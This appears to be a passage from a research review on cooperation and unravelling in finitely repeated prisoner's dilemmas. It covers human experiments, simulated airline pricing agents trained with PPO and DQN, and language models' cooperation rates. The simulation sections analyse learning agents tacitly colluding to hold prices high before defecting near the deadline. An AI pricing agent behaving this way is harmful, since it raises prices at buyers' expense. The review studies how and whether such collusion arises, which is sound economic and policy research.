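| D4 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.83/2.83 = 1.00 | 29% | 20% |
| D8 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.83/6.83 = 0.41 | 49% | 57% |
| E4 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42/3.42 = 0.41 | 49% | 45% |
| E8 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42/7.42 = 0.19 | 80% | 88% |

In the first 15 games, cooperation rates were almost identical in D8 and E4, which have the same basin size. Someone who works backward from the end needs eight steps to reach round 1 in D8 and only four in E4. If the difficulty of induction kept people cooperating, D8 should have started with more cooperation.

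In the later games D8 was 12 percentage points ahead. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only three sessions per treatment the experiment could have missed a modest effect of length. The results of the earlier experiments were broadly similar. In a statistical model of their data, each additional round raised the probability of cooperation in round 1 by about 3 percentage points. Once the model included the basin size, this effect fell to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant.

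The measure is about how games start and gives little information about how they end. In the later games, cooperation in the last round averaged 3% or 4% in all four treatments.

### Learning models fitted to players

Thirty games are too few to show whether unravelling would eventually reach round 1. Embrey and colleagues therefore fitted a learning model to each subject's choices and used it to simulate 1,000 games.

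In the model, a player keeps a weight for each strategy a partner might use. These are the threshold strategies and two versions of tit-for-tat, one of which starts by defecting. After each game, the player multiplies all the weights by a number θ and then adds 1 to the weight of the strategy that best fits what the partner just did. If θ is 1, the player weighs all past games equally, and if it is 0, only the last game counts. The player then chooses a strategy, usually one with a high expected payoff given these weights, and sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out.

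Simulated cooperation in E8 was still declining very slowly after 1,000 games. It could remain above 80% in round 1, but was about 20% in round 4 and 1% in round 8. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

The payoffs explain this difference more than the people do. When simulated players with the learning habits of the E8 subjects played D8, the difficult eight-round game, their cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games. In E8, most strategies earned similar amounts, so players lost little by defecting a round or two too late. By the thirtieth game, the best choice was to defect from round 5 or 6. In D8, constant defection was the best strategy from the beginning.

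Removing the most cooperative subjects from the E8 simulations sped up unravelling only slightly. Embrey and colleagues could not rule out that cooperation would eventually level off above zero.

### A month of daily play

Mao and colleagues tested this directly by bringing the same people back every weekday for four weeks. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played 20 ten-round games a day, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. The 94 who completed the experiment played an average of 375 of the 400 possible games.

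Cooperation unravelled at first. On day 1, more than 80% of players cooperated in round 1, and over the following days cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 steadily declined. But after about day 7, the distribution of first defections stopped changing significantly from day to day. By then each player had played about 140 games, several times as many as in a typical laboratory session.

The players had separated into two groups. Most began by cooperating throughout and then defected earlier and earlier, typically from a round between 7 and 10. But 36 of the 94, almost 40%, were resilient cooperators, who in at least 80% of their games from day 7 on cooperated until their partner defected. In an exit survey, 38 players described this as their strategy, and 33 of them were among the 36 that Mao and colleagues had identified from their choices. The share of games without any defection stayed between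 15% and 20%. This is also consistent with 40% of players never defecting first, since random pairing would then match two of them in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games.

Resilient cooperators earned less than the other players every day from the second day on, but their presence changed which strategy earned the others the most. Suppose that 40% of players are resilient and all the others defect from round 7. A player who waits until round 10 earns 52 points against a resilient cooperator and 40 against anyone else, or 0.4 × 52 + 0.6 × 40 = 44.8 on average. A player who defects in round 6, one round before the others, earns 44 against everybody.

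| Player first defects in | Average points |
|---|---|
| round 5 | 42.0 |
| round 6 | 44.0 |
| round 7 | 43.6 |
| round 8 | 43.2 |
| round 9 | 44.0 |
| round 10 | 44.8 |
| no round | 44.0 |

The incentive to defect before the others therefore disappears before unravelling reaches round 6. If the others defect from round 9, defecting before them earns 48 points and waiting earns 47.2. If they defect from round 8, both earn 46. Best replies therefore move the first defection earlier, to about round 8, and then later again. In the experiment, the players who were not resilient first defected in round 8.2 on average once behavior had stabilized.

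Mao and colleagues simulated 100 players to see how many resilient cooperators are needed to keep cooperation from unravelling. The resilient cooperators always played grim trigger. The other players kept count of the strategies their partners had used and tended to choose the threshold strategy with the highest expected payoff. With no resilient cooperators, cooperation unravelled to round 1 within 400 games. With 40%, players mostly defected from round 8, 9 or 10, and cooperation was still stable after 4,000 games. Below a critical share of about 10%, unravelling always reached round 1.

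The critical share is near 10% because, if everyone who is not resilient defects from round 1, waiting until round 10 to defect pays more than constant defection when the resilient share is above one in ten. The calculation is the same as for a single partner who might play grim trigger. In general, the share must be above ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ), which is about 17% in E8, 29% in D8 and 49% in D4. So a minority large enough to stabilize cooperation in one game could be much too small in another.

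The simulation assumes that resilient cooperators never change, so it can't show that real ones would keep cooperating for 4,000 games. The evidence that people do keep cooperating comes from days 7 to 20 of the experiment. However, cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 still declined somewhat within each day, then rose overnight by about 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The simulated players showed no such recovery. If people had played all 400 games without a break, unravelling might have gone further.

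The players also had reasons to cooperate that random pairing doesn't remove. Each of the two daily groups started with fewer than 60 people, so over 400 games a player would meet each of the others about seven times without knowing it. Some resilient cooperators mentioned other people's welfare or guilt about defecting first, but others said cooperation was rational in such a long experiment. The share of resilient cooperators could be smaller in a single large crowd of strangers.

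### What players expect in the last rounds

Players who are not resilient cooperators might still defect too late because they misjudge their partners. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) tested this in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. In one treatment, 158 subjects played 11 to 13 games with the payoffs and horizon of E8. From the fifth game on, they estimated in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, and accurate estimates improved their chance of a bonus.

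The subjects understood that the game was nearing its end. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in round 8 below 60%. In another treatment, where the game might continue after any round, subjects with the same history put it above 95%.

But subjects didn't expect cooperation to collapse as early as it did. For pairs that had cooperated in every round so far, subjects' estimates of cooperation were almost exactly right in round 6 but 13 percentage points too high in round 7. They anticipated only about 60% of the drop between the two rounds.

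An error of this size can delay defection. Suppose a pair has cooperated for five rounds and the partner will certainly cooperate in round 6. A player who defects in round 6 earns 63 points and then 39 in round 7. A player who waits until round 7 to defect earns 51 and then either 63 or 39, depending on whether the partner is still cooperating. Waiting earns more on average if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate in round 7. If the true probability is somewhat below one half, a player who overestimates it by 13 percentage points may wait even though defecting in round 6 would earn more on average.

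Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used and which they expected others to use. About 30% of subjects defected from round 7 on, and 22% from round 8 on. The best reply to the whole population was to defect from round 6 on, but players who waited until round 7 earned 97% as much. Those who waited until round 8 expected almost nobody to defect first in round 7. Most people's strategies were good replies to their own beliefs, and for about 80% of subjects those beliefs justified more cooperation than the population's actual behavior did.

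The 12% who always defected are an exception. They mostly expected their partners to cooperate until round 7, and always defecting was close to the worst possible reply to such partners, so pessimism can't explain their behavior.

Subjects' expectations adjusted with experience. The average probability they gave to their partner defecting starting in round 7 rose from 6% in the earlier games to 30% in the later ones. But behavior was changing too, and their estimates for round 7 did not catch up with it. This mistaken optimism slows unravelling, but by itself it gives no reason for unravelling to stop.

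John Kagel and Peter McGee observed the reasoning more directly by having teams of two play the game and recording their discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but they did not consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. People who reason like this take one step of the backward induction at a time, after learning from experience when their opponents defect.

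### A test of the reputation model

The model of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players imitate a tit-for-tat player to protect their reputation, also predicts that players cooperate until shortly before the last round. One result of Andreoni and Miller's experiment supports the model. Cooperation was highest in the treatment where subjects knew they had a 50% chance of playing against a computer programmed to use tit-for-tat.

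Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens when players can see their new partners' past choices. In each round of their ten-round game, one player moved first and the other responded. Subjects played five games against different partners, without knowing that anyone would later see their choices. They then played five more games against new partners. The second mover could now see all of the first mover's choices from the earlier games in both treatments, but the first mover could see the second mover's in only one.

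If reputation sustains cooperation, revealing a selfish second mover's history should end cooperation, because backward induction would then apply. Instead, first movers cooperated in 61% of rounds when they could see the second mover's history and in 53% when they could not. The difference is only weak evidence that revealing histories increases cooperation (p = 0.13, two-sided), but nothing suggests that it reduces cooperation.

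The behavior of individual players is harder to reconcile with the model. In the treatment that revealed histories, 38 second movers had records of mostly defecting at once or cooperating for a time and then defecting for good. The model implies that all 38 should have become defectors, but only 10 did. Of the 26 first movers who had usually opened the earlier games with defection, 19 switched to opening with cooperation once they could see their partners' histories. In the other treatment, 10 of 31 such first movers switched.

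Cox and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: each player roughly guesses when the partner will defect and responds to that guess without considering what the partner expects. Such a player can cooperate for a long time without being especially trusting. In the ten-round example, someone who thinks the partner's first defection is equally likely to come in any round does best by first defecting in round 7 or 8. This is close to what people actually do, even though the calculation does not involve reputation.

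These results don't rule out reputation altogether as an explanation. Players can also learn from a history of five games that a partner is more cooperative than expected, and they may doubt that others will draw the logical conclusion from what they have seen. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt found in 1988 that behavior in a similar investment game closely matched the reputation model, provided that about 17% of players who had a selfish incentive to defect were expected to cooperate anyway. But when Jack Ochs and a coauthor later changed the payoffs, players adjusted in the opposite direction from what the model predicted.

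### From people to programs

In these experiments, people received instructions that stated the payoffs and the number of rounds, and most cooperated in the first round before they had any experience of the game. A pricing program that starts with arbitrary Q-values has to discover the benefit of cooperation by chance, so it may never reach the high level of early cooperation from which people's behavior unravels. However, the longest of these experiments lasted 400 games, while Friedrich and colleagues train their agents for 1,000 or 50,000 episodes. Unraveling that seems to have stopped after 400 games could still continue over that many episodes.

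The finding about resilient cooperators is the hardest to apply to learning agents, because these people kept their strategy even though they earned less. In the example with 40% resilient cooperators, a player who never defects first loses only 0.8 points out of 44.8, so a program with noisy payoffs or little exploration might not detect the loss. It would then act like a resilient cooperator, though not out of concern for fairness, and further training could remove the behavior.

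The stabilizing effect also depends on a mixed population. A selfish player waits until round 10 to defect because the next partner may be resilient, but two programs that train only against each other never change partners.

The subjects' cooperation did not harm anyone outside the laboratory. People who cooperate out of fairness might feel differently about keeping prices high at the expense of buyers, so 40% is not a reliable estimate for human sellers either.

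Experience with other games can also affect how people play a game with a fixed horizon. *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (Cheng and Zhao, 2025) found that subjects cooperated more in games with separate rounds if they had first played a version in continuous time. Experience with separate rounds did not reduce cooperation in continuous time. A program might similarly carry learned behavior from one market to another, but only if its designers reuse the trained policy.

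Recent experiments that pair people with machines mostly use indefinitely repeated games, in which a player can't plan to defect in a known last round. In one, *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), subjects knew that they were playing against a computer programmed to use grim trigger, yet only 1–3% of them always made the choice that theory identifies as rational. Another, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), had 126 people play with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 and varied how often they could talk to it.

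## Simulated pricing agents in markets with a closing date

Friedrich and colleagues tested directly whether learning programs can collude if they know when the market will close. In their simulation, two airlines sell seats on the same route for the same day. An episode begins when the flights go on sale and ends at departure, 20 rounds later.

### Two airlines with limited seats

In each round, 1,000 potential customers arrive and each airline picks one of 15 prices. Customers choose by the same formula as in the market of Calvano and colleagues, with the same cost and quality, but each airline has only 8,800 seats for the whole episode, an average of 440 per round. If one airline sells out, later customers can only choose between the other airline and not flying. Before each round, an agent sees the previous round's prices, the number of seats each airline has left and the round number.

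The seat limit raises the competitive price. With unlimited seats, that price is about 1.47, but each airline would then sell about 471 seats per round and run out in round 19. An airline that expects to sell every seat gains less from a price cut, because the extra customers take seats it could have sold later. Friedrich and colleagues put the competitive price with limited seats at 1.693. The limit doesn't change the monopoly price of 1.925, because at that price each airline sells only about 365 seats per round and has some left over. The airlines choose from 15 prices between about 1.65 and 1.97.

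No formula gives the competitive price in this market, so it is calculated numerically. The calculation assumes that each airline sets all 20 of its prices before the episode starts. It improves one airline's prices at a time, holding the other's constant, until neither airline can do better. The solution it finds is the same price in every round.

Their collusion index first compares each airline's profit with the competitive and monopoly levels, round by round, and then combines the two airlines:

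Δᵢ = average over the 20 rounds of (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ = [(√Δ₁ + √Δ₂) / 2]²

If Δᵢ is negative, the index uses −√|Δᵢ|. The square roots lower the index when one airline profits at the other's expense. For example, the average gain is 0.1 in each of the following cases, but the index is 0.1 when both airlines gain 0.1, 0.05 when the gains are 0 and 0.2, and about 0.01 when they are −0.1 and 0.3.

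Moving from 0 to 1 on the index also raises profit by a smaller percentage here than in the market without seat limits. By the demand formula, an airline earns about 302 per round at the competitive price and 337 at the monopoly price, so full collusion raises profit by about 12%. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, it raises profit by about 52%. An index of 0.43 with limited seats means about 5% more profit than under competition, which two airlines could earn by both charging about 1.75 throughout. A direct comparison with the index values of 0.7 to 0.9 that Calvano and colleagues report is therefore misleading.

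### Two patterns of collusion

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of PPO agents and 100 pairs of DQN agents. Both kinds first learned to compete, because a rival that still chooses most of its prices at random can't reward cooperation. As the agents explored less, their prices rose together and then levelled off. Over the last tenth of training, the average index was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. PPO levelled off in far fewer episodes than DQN.

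The two kinds of agents behaved differently within an episode. DQN pairs raised their prices step by step, then both agents defected near the end. Their learned responses to each other's prices move them toward about 1.81, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. If both airlines charged 1.81 in every round, the index would be about 0.7, so the average index of 0.23 probably includes many rounds and pairs with much less collusion.

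PPO pairs started with high prices and gradually undercut each other during the episode. They seem to have avoided late-episode defection, since their prices had no sharp break at the end and Friedrich and colleagues describe the final prices as still at the collusive level.

The DQN pairs' late defection is hard to explain as an attempt to sell leftover seats. Demand is the same in every round, and a monopolist in this market would charge 1.925 until departure even though it would have seats left over. DQN agents trained without seat limits also defected near the end. They colluded more than the agents with limited seats, and charged high prices from the first round instead of raising them gradually.

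Friedrich and colleagues interpret the rise in prices at the start of the DQN episodes as signalling, with each agent raising its price to invite the other to follow. But they also find that if agents discount later profits, the competitive and monopoly prices both start lower and rise toward the end, so discounting could cause some of the early increase, though it can't explain the late fall.

They next forced one DQN agent to charge a competitive price in round 1 or round 9. The rival reacted only slightly, and the deviating agent quickly returned to nearly its previous price. Over the whole episode, the deviating agent broke even and the rival lost about 0.2% of its profit. A cut from 1.81 to 1.693 in round 9 would initially gain about 33, or half a percent of an episode's profit, so the rival's reaction must have cost the deviating agent roughly that much in later rounds. The punishment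 therefore cancels the gain from a single price cut without causing a net loss. They report no forced deviation in the last few rounds, where the response would matter most for the backward induction argument.

The DQN agents' policies also contain responses to situations that rarely occur. On average, they charge less after a rival cuts its price, and this response is stronger near the end of an episode. In the middle of an episode, an agent that has cut its own price immediately returns to a high price, but near the start or end it cuts further, which would make sense if a price war were likely to follow. PPO agents punish less. They undercut a rival that charges more, but tend to reset the price after the rival has deviated.

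### What changes the amount of collusion

Friedrich and colleagues varied one feature of the training or the market at a time, usually with 40 pairs for each setting.

| Change | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|
| More rounds per episode | More for both algorithms, though DQN pairs converge less reliably |
| Lower learning rate | Less for both |
| Fewer seats | Less for both |
| PPO learns from many parallel episodes at once | Almost none |
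| PPO makes more passes over the same data | More |
| DQN stores more past rounds | More |
| Agents can't see the rival's remaining seats | PPO falls from 0.43 to 0.41, DQN from 0.23 to 0.21 |
| Agents can't see the round number | PPO falls to 0.36, DQN to 0.19 |

They attribute the effect of longer episodes to the extra time for punishing deviations. But the average index could rise even if punishment played no part. If a pair has an index of 0.5 in every round except the last four, where it is 0, the average is 0.4 over 20 rounds and 0.45 over 40. To show that punishment matters, one would have to compare rounds at the same distance from the end, or from the start, in episodes of different lengths.

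PPO normally updates its policy after one episode. When it instead learned from many parallel episodes, played against the same rival but with different random choices, it settled on competition and stayed there. Friedrich and colleagues say that the variety makes it harder to recognise the rival's underlying policy and adapt to it. Another possible explanation is that the collusion relied on poor estimates of what each price earns, and that more data per update improves those estimates. Their finding that collusion increases when PPO makes more passes over the same small batch of data fits either explanation.

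An agent that can't see the round number can still see how many seats it has left, so hiding the round number need not increase collusion, even if agents defect late because they can see the end coming. At a price of 1.81, each airline sells about 405 seats per round, so it has about 4,750 left after ten rounds and 1,100 after 19. The trained agents follow much the same path in every episode, so the seat count indicates the round almost as well as the round number would. Even an airline that charges the highest price while its rival charges the lowest sells about 180 seats per round, so its seat count falls every round until it sells out.

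Hiding the round number therefore doesn't hide the end. A better test would also give the airlines unlimited seats, leaving only the last two prices as a possible clock. If late defection then disappeared, it would show that the agents had been using the round number or the seats to time it. (Experiments that change the ending itself are a separate matter.)

### Have the agents found part of the induction?

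Friedrich and colleagues conclude that DQN agents learn that late defection can't be punished but don't extend this reasoning back to the first round. They think agents are unlikely to discover the full backward induction argument through largely random exploration.

The payoffs near the end support the first part of this conclusion. After 19 rounds at 1.81, each airline has far more seats than it can sell in one round, so the limit no longer restrains competition. If its rival charges 1.81 in the last round, an airline earns about 328 by also charging 1.81 and about 366 by switching to the lowest available price. With plenty of seats left, the lowest price is the only one-round equilibrium on the price list.

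It is also the harshest punishment on the list. An airline that undercuts in the last high-price round therefore faces nothing worse than the low prices that would follow anyway, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the airlines still have plenty of seats, neither the late break of the DQN pairs nor PPO's high final prices can be exact best replies.

An agent has more trouble detecting this gain in earlier rounds. In round 20, undercutting adds 38 to a profit of 328, an increase of 12%. Suppose both airlines have learned to charge the lowest price from round 17 on. In round 16, undercutting still adds 38, but the Q-value also includes the four later rounds and is about 1,480, so the gain is only 2.6% of it. A neural network whose estimates are off by a few percent could learn to defect in round 20 and perhaps in a few rounds before it, but not in round 16. The induction would then stop partway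 even if the agent had explored enough.

Lack of exploration is a more likely reason that PPO doesn't learn to defect late. In 1,000 episodes, each PPO agent plays round 20 only 1,000 times, and its rival is still learning to compete for much of training. Under the published schedule, a DQN agent chooses its price at random in round 20 about 11,700 times, including about 1,300 times in the second half of training. PPO might have learned to defect late if it had trained for longer, so its higher average index doesn't show that it has a better way of sustaining collusion at the end.

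Limited seats give the airlines another reason to charge more than 1.693, one that involves neither punishment nor a failure to learn. Suppose one airline charges 1.693 in every round, whatever the other does. If the other also charges 1.693, it earns about 6,043 over the episode. If it charges 1.81 instead, its rival sells more seats per round and runs out after round 17. The higher-priced airline is then the only seller in the last three rounds and earns about 6,152 in total.

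Under the published demand formula, 1.693 is not quite an equilibrium of the simulated market. Friedrich and colleagues' proof treats an airline's demand as a function of prices alone, ignoring the customers it gains when its rival sells out. The advantage of deviating is under 2%, but an index of 0.43 corresponds to only about 5% more profit than competition, so some of what registers as collusion on the index may be a sensible plan to let the rival sell out first. The runs without seat limits avoid this problem, and their combination of high prices and late defection is therefore the study's clearest evidence that DQN agents collude over a fixed horizon.

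### Punishment or failure to optimise

Economists have debated the same two explanations in markets that never close. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues argued for punishment. When they forced a trained agent to cut its price for one period, the rival usually responded with a price war lasting five to seven periods, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions. They also compared each agent's strategy with the best reply to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions with fairly extensive exploration, both agents played best replies along the path they actually followed, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%.

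Their third piece of evidence comes from agents that can't punish. Agents with no memory of past prices ended up close to competition. The index also fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 as the weight on future profits was reduced to 0.35. If high prices were merely a failure to learn, it is not obvious why they would depend so strongly on memory and foresight.

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin offered the main alternative explanation in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). As Friedrich and colleagues summarize it, agents explore too little and lock in on high prices early. Lambin and Epivent later showed that a price increase sets off the same price war as a price cut. A seller trying to deter undercutting would have little reason to punish a rival for raising its price, though an equilibrium strategy can include such a response.

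Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated these tests in October 2026 on 1,024 trained pairs, with learning switched off. They confirmed that the rival responds to a price cut, that it responds to a price increase in the same way, and that a one-period cut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. In 89% of pairs, the two strategies lead back to the same price or the same repeating cycle whatever the last prices were. The return to high prices is therefore weak evidence that the agents recognise a deviation, because prices would return there after any disturbance.

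Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar result: 92% of their sessions return to the long-run prices from any starting point. They took this as evidence that agents learn to resume cooperation after a price war. They also argued that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not cut prices further after a small deviation, whereas their agents did. But two learned strategies can produce these further cuts and the later recovery without deterring deviation, so forcing a price cut is not enough by itself to show that the strategies are a deterrent.

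In a more informative test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one agent and calculated the most profitable strategy against it, allowing any sequence of prices instead of a single cut. On average, this strategy earned 17.5% more than the trained agent did. Both agents were playing best replies in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The punishment deters a single cut followed by a return to the old strategy, but an agent that plans around its rival's response can do much better.

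This looks very different from the 0.2% loss that Calvano and colleagues found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the earlier figure measures a one-step deviation, after which the agent returns to its own strategy. Training also explains some of the difference. When they trained five pairs of agents until their strategies stabilised, as in the original study, the gain from the best reply fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how much further the gain might fall, but the result supports incomplete optimisation as the reason prices stay high.

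Their agents also failed to cooperate with a partner that does punish. When the trained agents were paired with a program that plays grim trigger and starts at a cooperative price, 77% of them undercut it within four periods and never got the high price back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write a grim-trigger strategy into the same Q-table by hand, so the table's size doesn't explain the failure.

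### A best-response test before the deadline

A fixed horizon makes these explanations easier to separate, because the value of future punishment falls to zero at a known time. The last round resembles the experiment in which Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profits. DQN's late break is expected if its high prices depend on later rounds, while PPO's high final prices can't depend on punishment within the episode. But an agent that has learned only the easiest part of the problem would also defect late, so DQN's break doesn't prove that punishment sustains the earlier prices.

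A researcher could freeze one of the trained DQN agents and calculate the best reply to it by working backward from round 20. With unlimited seats this would be easy, since 225 combinations of last prices over 20 rounds give only 4,500 situations. With limited seats there are far more situations, but the researcher could instead train a new agent against the frozen one.

The result would almost certainly show some gain, since undercutting just before the rival does is always profitable. The size and timing of the gain would show how well the rival's threat works. Suppose both airlines charge 1.81 through round 16 and the lowest price after that. If the frozen rival punishes effectively, the best reply is to keep charging 1.81 through round 15 and undercut in round 16, for a gain of about 0.6% of the episode's profit. If the rival instead charges 1.81 in every round no matter what, the best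 reply is to undercut from the beginning. An airline charging about 1.77 could sell all its seats and earn about 340 per round instead of 328, or 4% more.

A small gain from undercutting only near the end would support the view that the agents have learned part of the backward induction and that punishment deters undercutting in earlier rounds. A gain from undercutting in round 1 would mean that the agents had never learned to take that profit. Friedrich and colleagues report single forced deviations, which can't distinguish these cases, for the same reason that the test of a one-period price cut was inconclusive in the market without an end.

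*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) uses a related method. It starts from the bids the agents have learned, lets the agents take turns switching to a best reply, and compares their rewards with the original ones. In a market with a closing date, the same procedure would directly simulate unravelling from a learned starting point, showing whether the first defection moves steadily toward round 1 once the agents stop relying on trial and error. The study finds that several separate indicators point to tacit collusion, particularly when the network limits power flow, but its results don't cover markets with a known last round.

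### Do other algorithms collude?

The higher index for PPO is surprising given the results of *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025). That paper compared algorithms in three pricing games without a closing date, including the one that Calvano and colleagues use. Tabular Q-learning produced the highest prices. PPO and DQN generally ended up closer to the competitive price, and a market with one agent of each kind was even less likely to sustain high prices. PPO and DQN also quickly outperformed Q-learning agents that had already trained elsewhere.

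Other recent results differ on how much the algorithm matters. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that agents with neural networks learn to collude faster than Q-learning agents, but only in some runs. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), a language model trained to set prices by adjusting its policy directly, as PPO does, showed no collusion at any of the 48 points tested, while a table-based Q-learner in the same environment did collude. In a simplified version of the game, the policy-based agent always cut its price after both sellers had charged a high one. The study's explanation is that the agent's internal representation doesn't clearly separate "the rival cut its price and I did not" from other situations.

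Friedrich and colleagues' results are not enough to conclude that PPO in general avoids late-episode defection. Their agents were trained differently from those in the other studies and had a limited number of seats to sell. Seat limits change both the competitive price and the profit from undercutting. No other study trains independent agents in the same closing-date market.

*Can Dynamic Pricing Algorithm Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Gu, 2023) also simulates two airlines with a departure date, and appears at first to find much stronger collusion. Each airline has 50 seats and decides ten times over a 180-day booking period whether to sell both leisure and business tickets or only business tickets. Leisure tickets always cost $80 and business tickets $240. After training, the two airlines together earn about 96–98% of the maximum revenue a monopolist could earn if it knew all future bookings.

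But a single central controller learns from both airlines' experience and sets prices for both, and the airlines share a common reward. Neither can profit by taking customers from the other, so neither has a reason to defect in the last round. Gu acknowledges that the assumptions about capacity rule out the incentive to deviate. The simulation is therefore a poor test of whether independent agents would learn to cooperate, though it is a good model of two airlines that hand their pricing to one system. Gu also cites an earlier airline simulation by Nicolas Bondoux and colleagues (2020), in which two competing deep-learning agents set their own prices and their competition could lower prices and revenue.

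### From the simulation to the market

Even if agents can learn to collude before a deadline, they need many training episodes. If each episode were one daily flight, 1,000 episodes would take almost three years and 50,000 would take 137 years. An airline could learn faster by combining data from many routes, but would probably do most of the training in a simulation. *Artificial Collusion* raises a similar objection to the Q-learning results, finding that the algorithm learns collusive equilibria only over periods too long to matter to a firm. Competitors would also have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, and *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much coordination would itself suggest an explicit agreement.

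Agents trained in separate simulations may not be able to collude when they meet. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained agents with new partners, the profit-based collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, before further learning partly restored it. With learning switched off, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a fall from 0.67 to 0.13 in an index based on prices. Newly matched agents did no better if they had reached the same price with their original partners. A collusive policy learned in an airline's own simulation would therefore offer little protection against competition in the first real episode, even before the last round.

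Real firms may not use these algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations and does not show which algorithm the stations used. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helps each station predict its own demand. Later papers cite different sizes for the effect, with Deng and colleagues giving an average increase of 9%, from the 2020 version of the study, and Friedrich and colleagues giving 38%, from the 2024 version.

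Petrol stations have no closing date, so these data provide no evidence about late defection. Data on airline or hotel bookings would be more useful, but late prices in these markets also change as the mix of customers changes. In Gu's standard market, an average of 40 business and 90 leisure customers try to book. Business customers book about 12 days before departure on average, and leisure customers about 108 days before. Under these assumptions, about 32 of the 40 business customers and almost no leisure customers arrive in the last tenth of the booking period.

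If both kinds of ticket stay on sale, the average price of new bookings rises from about $83 54 days before departure to about $235 at 27 days, even though neither fare changes. A breakdown of collusion during those four weeks could appear in the data only as a smaller increase than usual. A fall in late prices would not prove defection either, because an airline with many empty seats may need to cut its price even without a rival.

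Routes with only one airline offer a partial solution, because they have similar late demand but the airline has no rival to collude with. A researcher could compare how prices change as departure approaches on these routes and on routes with two airlines, using flights with similar customers and similar shares of unsold seats. If the agents collude and then defect like the DQN pairs, prices on the two kinds of routes should be close for most of the booking period and diverge near departure. If the airlines compete throughout, prices should differ much earlier.

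The timing of adoption could help to separate the effect of the algorithms from ordinary competition, as it did for petrol stations. The most informative change would appear only after both airlines on a route have adopted learning software. Even then, a late drop in prices relative to single-airline routes would not show whether punishment had kept prices high before. Booking data record the prices that airlines charged, but not how a rival would have responded to different prices. Learning that would require access to the pricing programs, or at least an accidental price cut unrelated to demand.

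Airlines also compete again on the next day's flight and on other routes. Gu cites several studies that find higher average fares where the same airlines compete in more markets, possibly because an airline that undercuts its rival on one route risks a response on all the others. Prices that stay high until departure could therefore mean that the airlines' programs have failed to learn late defection, or that the last day of sales for one flight is not the last round of their game.

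## Language models told which round is the last

The pricing agents that Friedrich and colleagues trained had to learn by trial and error that nothing follows round 20, but a language model can read this in its instructions. Its training text almost certainly includes accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and backward induction, so it may be able to apply the argument before the first round.

A language model's weights normally don't change as it plays. Before each round, the researchers send it a prompt with the rules and the moves so far, and its choice can respond only to that text. Unless the prompt also includes a record of earlier games, the model can't learn from them to defect earlier in the next one, although it could still defect from round 1 by working through the whole backward induction argument at the start.

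### Cooperation in round 10

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports results for 25 models from seven developers. The prompt stated that the model would play ten rounds with the same player, gave the current round number, and used neutral letters for the actions. The analysis of how games end covers 7,668 ten-round sequences. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of games in which each cooperated.

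| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
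| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. The two Claude Opus models still cooperated in more than half of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54% of games in every round through round 9, but in no games in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit any of these, since its cooperation fell by almost half in round 10 but did not disappear.

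These percentages combine results from ten different games. Only four are prisoner's dilemmas, and in the harshest of those (T = 7, R = 3, S = 0) two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. The samples for the more capable models are also small, with 72 games for Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Retaliation against particular opponents

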